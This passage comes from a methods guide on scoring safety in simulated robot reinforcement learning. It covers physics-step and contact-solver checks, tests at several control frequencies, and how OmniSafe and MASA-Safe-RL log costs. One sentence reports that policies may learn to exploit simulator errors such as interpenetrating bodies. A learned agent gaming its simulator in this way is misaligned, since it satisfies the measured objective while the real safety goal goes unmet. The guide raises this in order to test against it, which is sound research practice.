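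Merging excursions less than 0.1 seconds apart before applying the minimum duration restores a long excursion that had been split into short ones. But with checks every 2 ms, the same merging joins false readings from a robot 5 mm outside the hazard into a long false excursion. A minimum duration is fine for exact simulator positions, where it removes brief, unimportant touches. For noisy sensors, two thresholds seem better.

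### Check the physics step and the contact solver

The refinement test can't go below the physics step, which the researcher also chooses. To test that choice, the researcher halves the physics step and reruns the same finished policy, with twice as many physics steps per decision to keep the control frequency the same. This time the motion can change, because the simulator computes it differently.

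Contacts are the main concern. *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* (2025) throws simple shapes onto a surface in MuJoCo and finds errors caused by the time step. A smaller step reduces these errors. The paper's own simulator shortens the step only around a contact, which takes less computation than using short steps throughout. When steps vary in length, the number of unsafe steps no longer gives the unsafe time, so a logger has to add up their lengths.

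Even with a tiny step, the force depends on how the simulator models contact. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021) describes three simulators that differ here. Drake calculates the normal force from the depth δ by which two bodies overlap:

$$f_n = k\,(1 + b\dot\delta)_+\,\delta_+ .$$

k is the stiffness, b sets the damping, and the plus signs replace negative values with zero. MuJoCo solves an optimisation problem that approximates rigid contact. Bullet uses an iterative solver that may return an unfinished result when it reaches its iteration limit.

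The user's choice of contact stiffness k can determine whether a contact breaks a force limit. Without damping, a body of mass m that arrives at speed v produces a peak force of v√(km). Doubling k therefore raises the peak by 41%, for example from 220 N to 311 N, which exceeds the 280 N limit for a brief impact on the hand. Time inside a hazard is much less sensitive to k, because a hazard that is only a painted circle produces no contact force when driven through.

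The number of solver iterations matters too. *The Impact of Time Step Frequency on the Realism of Robotic Manipulation* (2023) explains that some solvers take one large time step with many iterations, while others take many small steps with one iteration each. If the number of iterations per step is fixed, halving the step also doubles the iterations per second of simulated time, so either change could explain a different score.

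According to *Physical AI* (2026), policies may learn to exploit simulator errors, such as bodies that sink into each other or contacts that stick when they should slide. It names the time step, collision geometry, solver tolerance and constraint softness as the settings that determine which of these errors a policy can find. A result that depends on force should therefore hold under at least two solver settings or in a second simulator.

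Retraining at a shorter physics step can change how well a policy learns, as well as how accurate the simulation is. *Learning with Muscles* (2022) compared simulated arms with muscles and with ordinary motors on a precise reaching task. When it cut the physics step from 5 ms to 1 ms, the results with muscles stayed about the same, apart from one unlucky run, but the arm that controlled torque directly learned much worse. The paper doesn't suspect numerical instability, since a smaller step makes the simulation more accurate. Whatever the cause, running a finished policy at the shorter step, without retraining, separates simulation errors from this kind of change in learning.

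Halving the physics step roughly doubles the simulation time, which is affordable for test episodes but often not for training.

### Run the final policy at several control frequencies

A policy trained at 50 Hz can also be run at 25 and 100 Hz, with the score still computed from the 500 Hz log. This half of the separating experiment needs no new training. If the unsafe time rises steeply at 25 Hz, the policy depends on quick corrections and may be unsafe on a robot whose computer sometimes lags.

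Two details can distort the results of this test. If an action means "move 2 cm", running the policy twice as often also doubles the robot's speed, so the researcher has to halve the movement per action. A policy with memory, such as a recurrent network, has also learned how much usually changes between consecutive observations. That amount differs at another frequency, so the policy's failures there may come from this mismatch as well as from slower reactions. Testing at three frequencies also takes three times as many episodes as testing at one.

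### What OmniSafe records

OmniSafe, a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, logs each episode's total reward ("EpRet"), total cost ("EpCost") and length in steps ("EpLen") for methods such as PPO-Lagrangian. Its logger averages these over episodes and adds the minimum and maximum only on request. The log does not include the time spent unsafe, the number of excursions or the worst severity within an episode. In the related library SafePO, an example in *Logger* also adds up one cost per environment step.

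OmniSafe's methods that learn a model of the environment can use a wrapper that repeats each action over several base steps. The wrapper's code adds up the costs from those steps, though its documentation doesn't specify how costs are combined. The wrapper stops repeating the action early if the episode ends or the robot reaches its goal, and it passes on the number of base steps it took.

However, cost rescaling can undo this in the log. When OmniSafe rescales costs to make training easier, it stores the original cost in the "info" dictionary. This happens inside the repeat loop, and the wrapper returns only the last dictionary. OmniSafe logs the original cost whenever the dictionary contains one, so the logged cost follows the last rule while the algorithm trains on summed costs. For the earlier sequence 0110 0010 1111, the log would show a cost of 1 and a length of 12. Rescaled rewards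 have the same problem, so an implausibly low reward can be a warning sign. Adding up the original values inside the loop too fixes both problems.

The published results probably don't contain this error. OmniSafe's *Model-based Algorithms* reports a cost of 61.2 on the Car robot's Goal task for PETS, a planner without a safety constraint. A README in a fork of OmniSafe recommends a repeat of five for such planners on navigation tasks. Under the last rule, 61.2 would mean about 306 unsafe steps in 1,000. Unconstrained PPO had about 54 on the corresponding Safety Gym task, so summed costs are far more plausible. But the benchmark page gives neither the repeat nor the recording rule, and readers shouldn't have to infer them.

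General-purpose wrappers need the same care. Gymnasium's *Action Wrappers* describes one that returns the accumulated reward and the final observation. The EvoRL documentation is more helpful because it warns that its wrapper accumulates only rewards, and it tells users to add their own code for other metrics.

### What MASA-Safe-RL records

Goodall, Adalat and colleagues (2025), in *MASA-Safe-RL*, present a newer library, which they describe as being at a very early stage. It attaches labels such as "blue" to each state, and a cost function turns the labels into a number. A monitor then produces the metrics. MASA's *Step-wise Probabilistic Constraint* and MASA's *Constrained Markov Decision Process (CMDP)* define them as follows:

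| Metric | Share of unsafe steps | Summed cost |
|---|---|---|
| Each step: "cost" | current cost | current cost |
| Each step: "violation" | 1 if cost ≥ 0.5, otherwise 0 | 1 if cost ≥ 0.5, otherwise 0 |
| Each step: "cum_cost" | – | total cost so far |
| Episode total | "cum_unsafe": number of steps with cost ≥ 0.5 | "cum_cost": total cost |
| Episode share | "p_unsafe": cum_unsafe divided by number of steps | – |
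| "satisfied" | 1 if p_unsafe ≤ α, otherwise 0 | 1 if cum_cost ≤ budget, otherwise 0 |
| Default limit | α = 0.01 | budget = 20 |

For a 20-second episode with binary costs, the default α allows about 0.2 seconds of unsafe time at any check rate. The default budget allows 0.4 seconds at 50 Hz and 0.2 seconds at 100 Hz.

The fixed threshold of 0.5 misses graded costs that stay below it. A cost of 0.4 at each of 100 steps adds up to 40, twice the default budget, but "violation" stays at 0. The threshold can also miss costs measured in seconds. An unsafe step at 50 Hz would cost 0.02, so a robot could spend the whole episode in a hazard with a "p_unsafe" of zero. With MASA, the conversion to seconds should therefore come after the monitor has counted the steps.

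Two smaller details can also change the numbers. According to MASA's *Constraints*, the monitor counts the starting state, so an episode of 1,000 actions has 1,001 checks. MASA-Safe-RL's *Wrappers* describes an option that adds a shaping term to the cost to guide learning and puts the result in the dictionary. A logger that reads the cost from there would record the shaped cost.

MASA makes it easy to compare scoring rules. Its *Constraints Tour* runs the same scripted actions under five constraints, including the two in the table, without training anything. The same approach would work for comparing check rates if the environment returned a label for every physics step.

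### Publish the settings and the old score

Someone who wants to repeat an experiment needs to know the settings behind the score. For a Point robot with an action repeat of two, they might read:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Physics step | 0.002 s |
| Base step | 0.02 s |
| Action repeat | 2, so one decision every 0.04 s |
| Training cost | sum over both base steps |
| Safety score | computed from every physics step |
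| Episode length | 20 s |
| Budget | 0.5 s of unsafe time per episode on average |
| Discount | 0.605 per second (0.99 per base step) |
| Excursion thresholds | 2 cm inside and 2 cm outside the edge |

The physics settings belong in an appendix. *FACT* (2026), a paper on building simulated copies of objects such as microwaves and cabinets, is a good example. It lists the MuJoCo version, the 1 ms physics step, the integration method, the solver with its tolerance and 80 iterations, and the friction and contact parameters. It also reports that the cabinet used a different tolerance.

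A new score can't be compared directly with years of published tables, but researchers can also calculate the old score from the fine log. For Safety Gym, they take every tenth reading, convert it to 1 or 0 and add up the results, so both scores come from the same test episodes. The old score can then be compared fairly with those of older algorithms if the policy also trained on the old cost and budget. If it trained on a new cost, the old score still describes its behaviour, but the comparison also reflects the new training target. Separating that effect from the algorithm's requires a second training run with the old cost.
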